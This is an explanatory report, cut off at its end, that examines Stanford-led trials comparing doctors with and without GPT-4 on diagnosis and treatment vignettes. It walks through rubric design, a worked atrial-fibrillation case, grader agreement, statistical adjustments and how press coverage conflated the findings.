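# Doctors with AI and chatbots alone on treatment decisions: the Stanford-led trials and how to judge them

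## What Stanford announced in April 2026 and which studies lie behind it

On 24 April 2026 Stanford Medicine publicised research in which doctors using an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot scored about as well on hard treatment decisions as the chatbot alone. These doctors outscored colleagues who had only internet search and standard medical references.

The chatbot was ChatGPT running GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in March 2023. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, and a chatbot is a conversational program built on one. No patients took part. Doctors read vignettes, which are written patient cases, and typed answers to questions about them. Other doctors then graded the answers against a rubric that lists what earns points. A score is the share of available points earned, so 40% on a long, thorough rubric does not count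 as a pass or a fail.

### Three trials in one announcement

Stanford's announcement combined three trials by overlapping teams. The diagnosis trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether access to GPT-4 helped doctors work out which disease a patient had. The question was practical because many American health systems had already given their doctors a chatbot, often with little or no training.

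*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports the treatment trial. Doctors had to decide what to do for the patient, including tests, drugs, timing and follow-up, which researchers call management reasoning. The finding Stanford publicised in April 2026, that doctors with a chatbot match the chatbot alone on treatment decisions, comes only from this trial.

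The workflow trial again studied diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 long custom instructions for working with a doctor and compared two arrangements. In one, the AI offered its opinion before the doctor had formed one, and in the other, it did so afterwards.

| Trial | Published | Doctors | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
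| Diagnosis trial, Goh and colleagues | 28 October 2024 | 50 | Diagnose up to six vignettes | GPT-4 | 76% with the chatbot, 74% without; chatbot alone 92% |
| Treatment trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) | 5 February 2025 | 92 | Decide what to do in up to five vignettes | GPT-4 | 43.0% with the chatbot, 35.7% without; chatbot alone 43.7% |
| Workflow trial, Everett and colleagues | 18 March 2026 | 70 | Diagnose up to six vignettes | GPT-4 with custom instructions | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second, 75% without AI; AI alone 87% |

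The figures for the diagnosis trial are medians, and the others are averages. The treatment trial's scores also cannot be compared with those from the other two, because it used different cases and a different answer key. A score of 43% on treatment therefore does not mean that a doctor did worse than one who scored 76% on diagnosis.

### Reading the numbers

All three trials assigned doctors to conditions at random. The treatment trial had 46 doctors in each group. Random assignment should spread skill, experience and familiarity with chatbots roughly evenly between two groups of that size, so if one group scores higher by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. "Chatbot alone" is a different sort of comparison, because no doctor contributed to the answers. In the diagnosis and treatment trials, researchers gave the vignettes to GPT-4 with a prompt they had developed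 beforehand.

The doctors were residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty under supervision, and attendings, who have completed that training and are responsible for patients. Attendings made up about half of the doctors in the diagnosis trial (26 of 50), nearly three quarters in the treatment trial (67 of 92) and less than half in the workflow trial (31 of 70). Nearly all the doctors in the workflow trial practised internal medicine, while the two earlier trials also included some emergency and family doctors.

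This report gives differences between groups in percentage points, meaning one percentage subtracted from another. Everett and colleagues describe the rise from 75% to 85% when the AI went first as a "9.9% increase", but it is an increase of 9.9 percentage points, or about 13% of the original 75%.

A confidence interval (CI) is the range of true differences compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. In the diagnosis trial the doctors with GPT-4 finished 2 points ahead, and the 95% CI ran from −4 to 8. So GPT-4 may have helped by as much as 8 points, or it may have set the doctors back by 4. Because zero lies inside that range, the difference is not statistically significant. In the treatment trial the estimated gain was 6.5 points and the CI ran from 2.7 to 10.2, all of it above zero. (Subtracting the averages in the table gives 7.3. The 6.5 comes from a statistical model that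 allows for some doctors being stronger and some cases harder than others.)

### A result fourteen months old

On 5 February 2025, the day the treatment trial appeared in *Nature Medicine*, Stanford first announced that doctors using a chatbot matched the chatbot alone, in a release by Armitage (2025), *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot*. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Harvard teaching hospital in Boston where several of the researchers work, put out its own release the same day, Mitchell (2025), *Better Together*. The trade publication Medical Economics also reported, in *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making but don't replace it*, that teams of doctor and chatbot had "matched AI performance". The Stanford release of April 2026 repeats Armitage's text nearly word for word and adds a part on the workflow trial under the heading "Order of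 operations".

The data are older still, because doctors took part in the treatment trial between 30 November 2023 and 21 April 2024. The newest answers were two years old when Stanford publicised the results again, and GPT-4 had been out for three years. The trial can support conclusions only about doctors of that period, most of whom did not use chatbots every week, working with GPT-4.

Doctors with a chatbot fell well short of the chatbot alone in the diagnosis trial, published in 2024, but matched it in the treatment trial, published in 2025. The dates of data collection also show that this difference is not due to doctors having had a year to learn. The diagnosis trial ran from 29 November to 29 December 2023, and the treatment trial started one day after it did. Both teams recruited through the same three institutions (Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia)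 and used the same commercial chatbot. Differences in the task, the cases and the scoring are more likely explanations.

The workflow trial is also a little older than its publication date suggests. Everett and colleagues enrolled their doctors between 16 December 2024 and 24 January 2025 and posted the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, in June 2025. The paper appeared in a journal, *npj Digital Medicine*, in the spring of 2026.

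### The Harvard-led study six days later

On 30 April 2026 the journal *Science* published a separate study that many readers will have confused with Stanford's announcement. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had posted it as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in December 2024. They tested OpenAI's o1 models, a newer kind of LLM that reasons step by step before it answers, on written cases and on the records of emergency patients in Boston.

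Harvard Magazine, in *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, described the study as led by Harvard researchers with collaborators at Stanford, and the author list is consistent with that. Peter Brodeur works at Beth Israel Deaconess and Thomas Buckley at Harvard Medical School. The three senior authors are Arjun Manrai of Harvard, Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess and Jonathan Chen of Stanford. Chen and Rodman were also senior authors on both the diagnosis and treatment trials.

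The studies share test cases as well as people. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same five treatment vignettes that the doctors had answered in the treatment trial, and it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 had. No doctor worked with o1-preview in the study, so the result is evidence about what a newer model can do alone and leaves open whether doctors using that model would score as high.

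### How the coverage ran the studies together

Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* shows how findings from two trials with different lessons were mixed together in public coverage. The headline is about diagnosis, but the line directly beneath it is about treatment decisions, on which doctors using AI "matched chatbot performance". In the diagnosis trial, which used plain GPT-4, the chatbot alone did far better than the doctors, and doctors who could use it gained almost nothing. This surprised the researchers, as Ethan Goh said in *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy*, an account from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A reader who took the headline and the line below it as one finding would wrongly conclude that doctors with a chatbot diagnose as well as the chatbot alone.

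In the article itself, Cohen doesn't confuse the journals, but he makes other mistakes. He illustrates his account of the treatment trial with a chart of diagnostic scores from the workflow trial. He also presents the workflow trial as a follow-up to the treatment result, but Everett and colleagues say they started from the diagnosis trial's finding that doctors using an LLM did worse than the LLM alone. They had also finished enrolling participants twelve days before the treatment trial was published. Finally, Cohen takes the matching scores to suggest that the strongest results came from collaboration "rather than either side working alone". The scores can't support that conclusion, because the chatbot alone scored just as high.

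A week after Stanford's announcement, the Science study received similar coverage. Sze (2026) reported it for a San Francisco television station in *New study suggests AI is starting to outperform doctors*, through an interview with Chen. She correctly called him one of its authors, but did not mention Harvard and linked to an earlier item on what a "new Stanford study found". A viewer could easily have concluded that a single Stanford study had tested the latest model and found that AI beat doctors at diagnosis and that doctors with AI matched it, but no such study exists.

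### One lung nodule, four reasonable next steps

The mix-up matters more because diagnosis and treatment decisions are different skills. In A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, a doctor who studies how colleagues make such decisions writes that a correct diagnosis is only half of the job. Goh compares diagnosis to finding the destination on a map app, and management to choosing the route. Brodeur told Harvard Magazine that management is probably the more complex of the two, because it depends on the circumstances as well as the objective features of the case.

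Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with an example. A patient is in hospital for another reason, and a scan shows a nodule, a small rounded spot, 2 centimetres across in the upper part of a lung. A nodule that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer. (Armitage's release described this as a high chance of "spreading throughout the body", which is a different claim, and Cohen repeated it.) There is one correct answer to what the nodule is, and a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of tissue for examination, could usually provide it.

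There are at least four defensible ways to manage the nodule. If the patient is unlikely to return for appointments, a biopsy before discharge may be best. If the health system can reliably arrange the visit and keep track of the patient, a scheduled biopsy after discharge is reasonable. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might first have a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which shows how active the tissue is and requires no cutting. For someone with a limited life expectancy from another illness, it may be wisest to repeat the imaging from time to time to see whether the nodule grows, though waiting has its own risks.

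The four cases have the same scan but differ in the patient's wishes and circumstances and in how well the local clinics work. A doctor who knew everything about lung cancer but nothing about these differences would have no good way to choose.

The two skills overlap somewhat, and the treatment trial also included other kinds of questions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) sorted their questions into three kinds and used a lung nodule to illustrate them. Asking what the nodule might be tests diagnosis, asking which features make cancer more likely tests recall of facts, and asking which circumstances should guide the next step tests management. Management questions are harder to grade because the examiner has to include enough about the patient's life in the vignette for a choice to make sense, and then give credit to more than one answer.

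## Writing the cases and the answer key

A doctor could reasonably choose any of four next steps for the patient with the lung nodule, so an examiner has no single correct plan to mark against. Someone has to decide beforehand which answers earn points and how many, and every score in the treatment trial depends on those decisions.

### Marking a plan when several plans are reasonable

Researchers in medical education have studied diagnosis for about a century but only recently began to treat management as a separate skill. Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018) discussed five differences between the two in their *JAMA* commentary *Management reasoning*, including that management changes over time and that a team carries it out.

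Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) developed the idea in a longer article, also titled *Management Reasoning*. They described diagnosis as mainly classification, in which a doctor attaches a label to a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results. In management, the doctor negotiates a plan and keeps monitoring and adjusting it. They called for tests that allow more than one acceptable solution.

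Doctors often rely on "management scripts" to make such plans quickly. These are mental outlines, built up in advance, that link the available options and the doctor's tasks in a sensible order. Illness scripts, which doctors use in diagnosis, instead describe how a disease develops, from risk factors to symptoms. A management script also has to allow for the patient's preferences and constraints.

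Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, developed this account by watching ten short videos of staged consultations. In one of the least effective consultations, the doctor fluently explained the reason for treatment, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects and arranged follow-up, but the patient never spoke. Ten staged videos are weak evidence for a theory of how doctors think, but this example shows why an examiner might want to credit the considerations a doctor weighs as well as the step the doctor picks.

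One way to do this is to have experts rate each plan as a whole. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which compared family doctors with AMIE, a research system from Google. Three specialists rated every plan on 15 scales, including whether it was appropriate overall and whether it was free of significant errors. The actors playing the patients also gave ratings. Specialists rating this way can mark down a dangerous plan and reward a good idea that nobody anticipated, but the result depends on each specialist's own standards.

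The other way is to list in advance the answers that earn points, as Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) did for the treatment trial. A reader can then trace every point to an item on the list, but a sensible answer earns nothing if it isn't there.

### Five cases from a podcast

The trial's five cases come from "Grey Matters", a series on management reasoning from the internal medicine podcast Core IM. A panel of generalists and specialists, including five of the trial's authors, wrote the cases to explore how doctors decide when there is no clear right answer. The cases are based on real patients, with identifying details removed, and the team chose them to cover a broad range of general medicine.

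Goh, Gallo and colleagues state that neither GPT-4 nor the doctors could have seen the cases before, because the team had adapted them specially. This is true of the wording, but the subjects were already public. Core IM's *#117 Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) came out ten months before the first doctor took part. It covered when to start blood-thinning drugs for an irregular heartbeat after surgery and which heart monitors to use after discharge, both of which are questions in the trial's fourth case. Core IM's *#111 Discharges with Incidental Findings* (2022) covered lung nodules found by chance, the trial paper's main example.

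This probably matters little for the comparison between the two groups of doctors, because some doctors in either group may have heard the episodes and both groups could search the internet during the test. An advantage for the chatbot alone is harder to rule out, since OpenAI has not disclosed what text it used to train GPT-4.

Doctors received each case in sections and could not change an answer once new information arrived. This imitates a hospital stay, where doctors have to act before later results are available. GPT-4 probably received the whole case before answering the first question, which would have made its task easier. The trial's supplement shows the prompt for one case as a single text containing both parts of the story and all the questions.

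The researchers based the number of cases on pilot sessions in which nobody finished more than five in an hour. In the trial, they gave doctors an hour and told them to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing all the cases.

### How the panels decided what earns points

For each case, Goh, Gallo and colleagues convened five experts: one member of the study team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. The experts refined the rubric through what the paper calls a modified Delphi process. In a standard Delphi process, experts judge a list of items separately and usually anonymously, then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. They repeat this until they largely agree. Answering separately makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others.

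"Modified" can refer to many departures from this procedure, such as open discussion between rounds. The trial paper does not report how many rounds there were or how much agreement an item needed to get onto the list. The team then tried each rubric on two pilot groups and revised it using their feedback.

The panels awarded points for every answer they considered reasonable, up to a maximum for each question, and deducted none for wrong answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues defend this as common practice in clinical examinations, including the British test known as PACES, and say it makes the results easier to interpret. But a doctor who proposes one good treatment and one bad one gets the same mark as a doctor who proposes only the good one. The maximums were meant to stop people from collecting points with long lists. Still, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) conceded in the trial's preprint,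 *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that wordiness alone might explain the better scores of doctors with GPT-4.

The rubric has no pass mark, because the panels never decided what an adequate answer would contain, so 43% is not a failing score. To score 100%, a doctor with about 12 minutes per case would have to cover everything on a list that five experts had compiled and revised at leisure. A doctor could leave out more than half of that list and still treat the patient well, and Goh, Gallo and colleagues state that there is no clear cutoff for high-quality care. Higher scores are possible, though, since o1-preview later earned about twice as many points as GPT-4 on the same cases.

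### Case 4: an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery

The supplement prints one case in full. A 72-year-old woman with acid reflux, type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure arrives with fever, chills and abdominal pain. A scan shows that her inflamed gallbladder has perforated and that the lining of her abdomen is inflamed. Surgeons remove the gallbladder in an urgent open operation, which goes well.

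The next day a nurse reports that the woman's heart monitor has picked up atrial fibrillation. In this condition the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating properly, so blood can pool there and form clots. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants ("blood thinners") lower this risk but make bleeding more likely, which is a particular concern soon after an operation.

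The woman has had three episodes in 24 hours, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds, and has not noticed any of them. She is otherwise recovering. The first question is whether she needs any more monitoring, tests or treatment.

The second part of the case is set on the fourth day after surgery, the day before she is due to go home. After two days without an episode, she has another that lasts two hours and stops on its own. The remaining questions are whether to start a full-dose anticoagulant, which factors matter to that decision, which drug would be best, and whether to send her home with a portable heart monitor.

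The length of the episodes matters for diagnosis. The podcast's notes, which the medical blogger Wade reproduces, set the threshold for diagnosing atrial fibrillation at either a standard 12-lead heart tracing or at least 30 seconds on a monitor. The three early episodes were shorter than 30 seconds. The two-hour episode meets the threshold, and a tracing confirmed it.

The rubric has 23 points: 4 for the first question, 9 for the decision on anticoagulation and the factors behind it, 3 for the choice of drug and 7 for the monitor. The supplement also prints two doctors' answers, with only their total scores of 21 and 8, and an answer from GPT-4 without a score. The marks in the table below are therefore this report's own, based on a strict reading of the rubric.

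| What earns points | Available | Doctor graded 21 | Doctor graded 8 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1.** Low-dose anticoagulant to prevent clots in the veins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thyroid test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart ultrasound, blood salts, other triggers (any two) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Question 2.** Yes, start full-dose anticoagulation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient's preference or tolerance of risk | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
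| Stroke-risk score | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bleeding-risk score, length of episodes, number of episodes, ultrasound findings, share of time in atrial fibrillation (any three) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Question 3.** A suitable anticoagulant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Question 4.** Yes, send her home with a monitor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A suitable type of monitor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost, insurance approval, length of monitoring, likelihood of a lethal rhythm (any two) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
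| Use the results to decide on anticoagulation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use them to decide on control of heart rate, control of rhythm, or more tests (any two) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **23** | **20** | **8** | **15** |

The strict reading gives the doctors 20 and 8 points, close to the graders' official 21 and 8. A more generous marker could give the weaker answer two more points, one for ordering a blood test for heart damage and one for mentioning the length of the episodes. GPT-4's 15 could also be off by a point or two.

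#### The two doctors

The high-scoring doctor would start anticoagulation. The answer includes the patient's score of 4 on CHA2DS2-VASc, a scale that estimates stroke risk from age, sex and medical history. It also covers her risk of bleeding and whether she is willing to take the drug, can afford it and can see a doctor after discharge.

The low-scoring doctor would hold off because the surgery was recent and the episodes had been short, and would instead arrange a monitor and an early cardiology appointment. This doctor lists only medical history, activity level, discharge blood tests and close follow-up as factors in the decision, and none of these is on the panel's list.

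Both doctors name apixaban, a common anticoagulant, and choose the same kind of stick-on monitor, but their scores in the table differ by 12 points. Only two of those points come from their opposite decisions on anticoagulation, while seven come from factors that only the first doctor named. The rubric thus mostly measures how fully doctors write out their reasoning, so one who considered all of these factors but typed only two lines would score badly.

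Eight points out of 23 is 35%, roughly what doctors without GPT-4 averaged across all five cases. The cases differ in difficulty, so the answer may not have been typical for case 4. But the similar scores suggest that an average score in this trial can correspond to a short, cautious plan that many colleagues would accept.

The better answer also has a weakness that could not lower its score, because the rubric had no deductions. In reply to the first question, when the patient had had only three episodes of under 20 seconds and was one day out from open abdominal surgery, the doctor already writes that she "warrants anticoagulation" and would probably start apixaban if she had no risk factors for bleeding. According to guidance in the notes that Wade reproduces, patients restarting such drugs should wait about a day after an operation with a low or moderate risk of bleeding, and two to three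 days after one with a high risk. The doctor does not say when the apixaban should start, so this may be loose wording.

#### GPT-4's answer

On the first question, GPT-4 earns three of the four points, for a heart ultrasound and tests of blood salts and thyroid function. It misses the low-dose anticoagulant that hospitals give after surgery to prevent clots in the veins. On a strict reading, both doctors miss it too.

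GPT-4 lost the most points on the second question. The researchers had instructed it in the prompt to answer yes-or-no questions directly. But when asked whether it would recommend anticoagulation, it replied that it was "challenging to make a definitive recommendation" without more information about the patient. The case contains everything needed to calculate her stroke-risk score. She gets one point each for her age, sex, high blood pressure and diabetes, for a total of four. GPT-4 listed most of these factors in its next answer but never added them up.

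It also leaves out what the patient herself wants. It loses two points for this, as many as the decision itself is worth. The omission is striking because patients' preferences are central to the theory of management reasoning. GPT-4 still gets five of the nine points because it names the stroke-risk score, the bleeding-risk score, and the length and frequency of the episodes.

GPT-4 gets three out of three on the third question for suggesting apixaban or dabigatran. The same answer refers to the patient's "stable renal function (CKD stage II)", meaning mild chronic kidney disease. Neither the printed case nor the printed prompt mentions kidney disease, and the only abnormal blood result in the case is a white cell count returning to normal. Kidney function matters for these drugs because they leave the body partly through the kidneys. A supervisor on a ward would want to know where the diagnosis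 came from, but the answer loses no marks for it under the rubric.

GPT-4 earns four of seven points on the last question. It would send the patient home with a monitor, picks a suitable type, and would use the results to decide on anticoagulation and on drugs to control the rhythm. It bases the choice of monitor on how often the episodes occur, whether the patient can use the device and what the doctor wants to find out. These reasons are sensible, but they earn no points because the panel's list has cost, insurance, length of monitoring and the danger of a lethal rhythm instead. A lenient marker could give a point for length of monitoring, since GPT-4 had just recommended a different device for longer use.

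Fifteen points is 65%, well above GPT-4's average of 43.7% across the trial. The researchers ran the prompt five times for each case, so the printed answer may be one of the better attempts, or case 4 may have suited the model. Other attempts may also have answered the anticoagulation question outright. Still, in this answer GPT-4 declined to make the central decision and scored nearly twice as high as a doctor who made it.

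### Whether "yes" deserves its two points

The panel awarded two points for starting anticoagulation and none for a reasoned decision to wait. European guidelines offer some support for this scoring, since the woman in case 4 is not at low risk of stroke. Wade, in *Linking To The 2024 ESC Guidelines On Atrial Fibrillation*, quotes the European Society of Cardiology's general advice to offer anticoagulation by default to all eligible patients except those at low risk.

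The society's 2022 guideline for surgery other than heart surgery is more tentative. The medical news service MDedge reported that, under this guideline, doctors "should consider" long-term anticoagulation for patients at risk of stroke who develop atrial fibrillation after such an operation, taking into account the expected net benefit. A doctor could consider it and reasonably decide against it.

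The podcast behind the case is even more tentative. The notes that Wade reproduces say that there are "no clear guidelines" for these patients, that practice varies and that doctors must tailor the decision to the individual. They list Jason Freed, a co-author of the trial, as a contributor. The case was chosen because experts disagree about it, but the rubric treated one side as correct.

Much of the disagreement is about whether atrial fibrillation brought on by surgery is the same problem as atrial fibrillation that arises by itself. The podcast's notes cite evidence that anticoagulants reduce strokes by a similar proportion in both. PHRI's *ASPIRE AF Protocol* (2020), a set of slides from the researchers running the main trial on the question, cautions that the benefit may differ because the strokes may have different causes. According to the podcast's notes, anticoagulation during sepsis,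 the body's dangerous reaction to infection, did not reduce the risk of stroke and increased bleeding. The woman in case 4 had a serious infection, peritonitis, but was recovering by the fourth day.

Newer reviews have not resolved the matter. *Post-operative atrial fibrillation and stroke after non-cardiac surgery* (2025), a meta-analysis, starts from uncertainty about stroke risk in these patients, whose atrial fibrillation often goes away. Richter, Wachter and colleagues (2026) concluded that the condition is associated with more strokes and deaths, but that large trials are still needed to establish whether anticoagulation is effective and safe.

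One such trial, ASPIRE-AF, randomly assigns patients who had temporary atrial fibrillation after surgery to an anticoagulant or to none, then counts strokes and other cardiovascular events. FindATrial's *Preventing strokes in patients with recent atrial fibrillation after noncardiac surgery*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 2,270 patients at 105 sites. The woman in case 4 would probably qualify, since the trial accepts people aged 65 to 74 with a stroke-risk score of at least 2. Doctors can ethically randomize such a patient only if they do not know which option is better.

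ASPIRE-AF does not appear to have reported results as of early December 2026. FindATrial's copy of the registry entry shows most of the listed sites still recruiting, while MedPath's *Anticoagulation for Stroke Prevention In patients with Recent Episodes*, a copy of the European entry, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

A different trial that came out in August 2026 is only indirectly relevant. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) summarises the trial, which compared anticoagulation with no anticoagulation in people who had atrial fibrillation and a single risk factor for stroke, and who had not just had surgery. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologist Paulus Kirchhof wrote that the results may encourage doctors to treat such patients, but that no treatment may be preferable for those who spend little time in atrial fibrillation. The woman in case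 4 has more risk factors than these patients, which favours treatment, but she has spent only about two hours in atrial fibrillation over four days.

Both "yes" and "not yet" are therefore defensible. The disputed item is worth two of the 23 points on case 4. If every doctor with GPT-4 had answered yes and every doctor without it had answered no, this item would have separated the groups by 8.7 percentage points on that case and by about 1.7 points on the average of the five cases. It therefore cannot account for the measured difference of 6.5 points. The other four rubrics may contain similar judgement calls, but the supplement does not print them.

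Core IM has since returned to the same clinical problem in *#208 AI vs. Human with Post-Op AFib* (2026) to ask whether AI can practise medicine when the evidence is incomplete.

### How closely the graders agreed

Adam Rodman, Eric Strong and Kathleen Lane, all authors of the trial, used the rubric to grade the responses. They first practised on answers from ten people, marking them separately and then meeting to settle their differences. In the trial, two of the three marked each response without knowing which group it came from. If their totals differed by more than 10%, they met to discuss it. On a 23-point case, a gap of about two points therefore counted as agreement.

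Graders could often have guessed which answers came from the chatbot alone, so the blinding was probably imperfect for those answers. GPT-4 writes in complete, polished sentences, while the low-scoring doctor's answer to case 4 is full of ward shorthand such as "outpt f/u w/ cardiology".

By Goh, Gallo and colleagues' count, the graders agreed on 328 of 400 responses, or 82%. A raw percentage like this can flatter graders because they will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

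kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. If two graders each mark half of all answers right and half wrong, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. The trial used a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement as smaller when the two scores are closer together.

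Agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, was 0.80 across all the cases, which the researchers describe as substantial. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.90 on four of the cases but only 0.58 on Case 1, which is moderate by the usual rule of thumb. Because the graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4, inconsistent marking on one case would not by itself favour either group, but it adds noise to the scores.

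A high kappa also does not mean the rubric is right. Case 4 had the highest kappa of the five, at 0.90, even though its central question is still under study. The graders could agree on who had earned the two points for anticoagulation without anyone knowing whether anticoagulation was the better choice. Rodman and Strong had also helped to write the cases, so outside doctors using the same rubrics might agree less often. Goh, Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has gathered evidence on the rubrics' validity outside their study. Outsiders would find it hard to gather that evidence from the supplement, which prints case 4 but leaves out case 1.

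## Comparing the three groups and reading the word "match"

An imperfect rubric can still support a fair comparison if graders mark every answer the same way and the groups differ only in the tools they had. The treatment trial came close to meeting both conditions for its two groups of doctors. The chatbot alone differed from the doctors in several ways, so claims about it need more caution.

### How the trial ran

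For *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers recruited 92 doctors through email lists at three institutions and paid residents $100 and attendings $200 for a one-hour session. A study coordinator supervised the doctors in small groups, online or in a computer room. The researchers randomly assigned 46 doctors to each arm of the trial, and none dropped out.

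Both groups could use whatever they normally consult at work, including internet search and UpToDate, a subscription reference that summarises medical evidence. One group also had GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription. The researchers told the other group not to use any LLM.

Doctors in the GPT-4 group learned how to open and use the chatbot and could ask the coordinator for technical help, but they had no real training in writing prompts. The researchers limited the training to match what doctors were getting at work. The two groups had similar experience with GPT. In each group, 11 doctors used it at least weekly, while nine in the GPT-4 group and ten in the other had used it once or never.

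Doctors with a chatbot also use it in different ways. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* identifies four approaches in chat logs from two randomized trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, some pasted in parts of it, some typed their own summary, and some asked short questions, as they would with a search engine. Pasting the whole case and asking short questions were the most common, and no approach was associated with higher scores.

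To test the chatbot alone, the researchers wrote a prompt, refined it over several attempts, and pasted in each case with its questions. An LLM can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so they ran each case five times. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated runs for this reason. The five cases produced 25 answers, which the graders marked alongside the doctors'.

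These 25 answers were a benchmark and did not come from a randomized group. People who knew the cases wrote the prompt, and GPT-4 had no one-hour limit and probably received each case whole. Any of these differences, as well as the absence of a doctor, could explain a gap between the chatbot alone and the doctors.

### The scores, and why 7.3 became 6.5

The doctors completed 375 cases in total. The paper's tables list 178 in the GPT-4 group and 197 in the other group, but its text gives 176 and 199.

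The two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. The median score for cases doctors completed with GPT-4 was 41.3%, and a quarter of the cases completed without it scored above 47.8%. Many doctors with only conventional resources therefore wrote fuller plans than a typical doctor with GPT-4.

Doctors averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, a difference of 7.3 points, but the adjusted difference is 6.5. The 375 cases are not independent evidence because each doctor contributed up to five, so the researchers used a mixed-effects model. This estimates the effect of GPT-4 while accounting for how much each doctor and each case raises or lowers scores.

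A made-up example shows why this can change the answer. Suppose doctors average 50% on an easy case and 30% on a hard one, with or without GPT-4. One group completes ten easy cases and five hard ones, for an average of 43.3%. The other completes ten of each, for an average of 40%. The first group scores 3.3 points higher only because it completed fewer hard cases. A model that compares scores on the same case would show no difference.

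In the trial, doctors with GPT-4 completed 19 fewer cases than doctors without it, so the two averages probably reflect slightly different mixes of cases and doctors. The adjusted estimate is 0.8 points lower than the raw one, which suggests that this difference made GPT-4 look slightly better. The raw scores are public, so anyone can check this.

### Results by type of question

Two of the researchers sorted the questions into management, diagnosis and recall of facts. They also labelled each one by whether it needed details of the case or only general knowledge, so each question counts towards two rows of this table.

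| Questions | With GPT-4 | Without | Adjusted difference (95% CI) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0% | 35.7% | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | below 0.001 |
| Management | 40.5% | 33.4% | 6.1 (2.5 to 9.7) | 0.001 |
| Diagnostic | 56.8% | 45.8% | 12.1 (3.1 to 21.0) | 0.009 |
| Factual | 62.9% | 53.8% | 9.6 (−3.1 to 22.3) | 0.14 |
| Case-specific | 42.4% | 34.9% | 6.2 (2.4 to 9.9) | 0.002 |
| General | 29.4% | 26.5% | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.9) | 0.2 |

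A P value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if GPT-4 had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

The trial does not establish whether GPT-4 helped doctors recall facts, though the table could easily be read as showing that it helped only with decisions. The estimated gain on factual questions is larger than the gain on management questions, but it is much less certain because fewer than half of the completed cases had factual questions.

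The case-specific and general rows also don't show that GPT-4 helped more with one kind of question than the other. The gain was significant on case-specific questions and not on general ones, but the two intervals overlap for most of their length. To show a difference, the researchers would have had to test one gain against the other. In the preprint, Goh and colleagues still concluded that GPT-4 brought "particular gains in contextual and patient-specific decision-making". That claim is not in the abstract of the journal version.

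Making five comparisons also raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.01. The results for management, diagnostic and case-specific questions are all still significant at that threshold, though the diagnostic result only barely is.

### Doctors with GPT-4 did beat doctors without it

The best-supported claim in Stanford's announcement is that doctors with a chatbot outscored doctors with conventional resources. It comes from the randomized comparison, and a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The gain shrank but remained when the researchers adjusted for answer length and time spent. Mitchell based the Beth Israel Deaconess release on this comparison.

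The size of the gain is less certain. On a 23-point case such as the one about atrial fibrillation, the interval of 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points equals about half a point to a little over two points. McKinney and colleagues, who include Ethan Goh, caution that a P value below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is large or clinically important.

The main analysis also left out cases that doctors did not finish. Each group had 46 doctors with five cases each, so it could have completed 230. If every unfinished case had scored zero, the averages would have been about 33% with GPT-4 and 31% without, and the lead would have shrunk to less than 3 points. This is a harsh assumption, because the researchers had told the doctors to put quality ahead of finishing, and a half-finished case would have earned some points. But it shows that some of the lead depends on scoring doctors per completed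 case rather than per hour.

### What it would take to show a match

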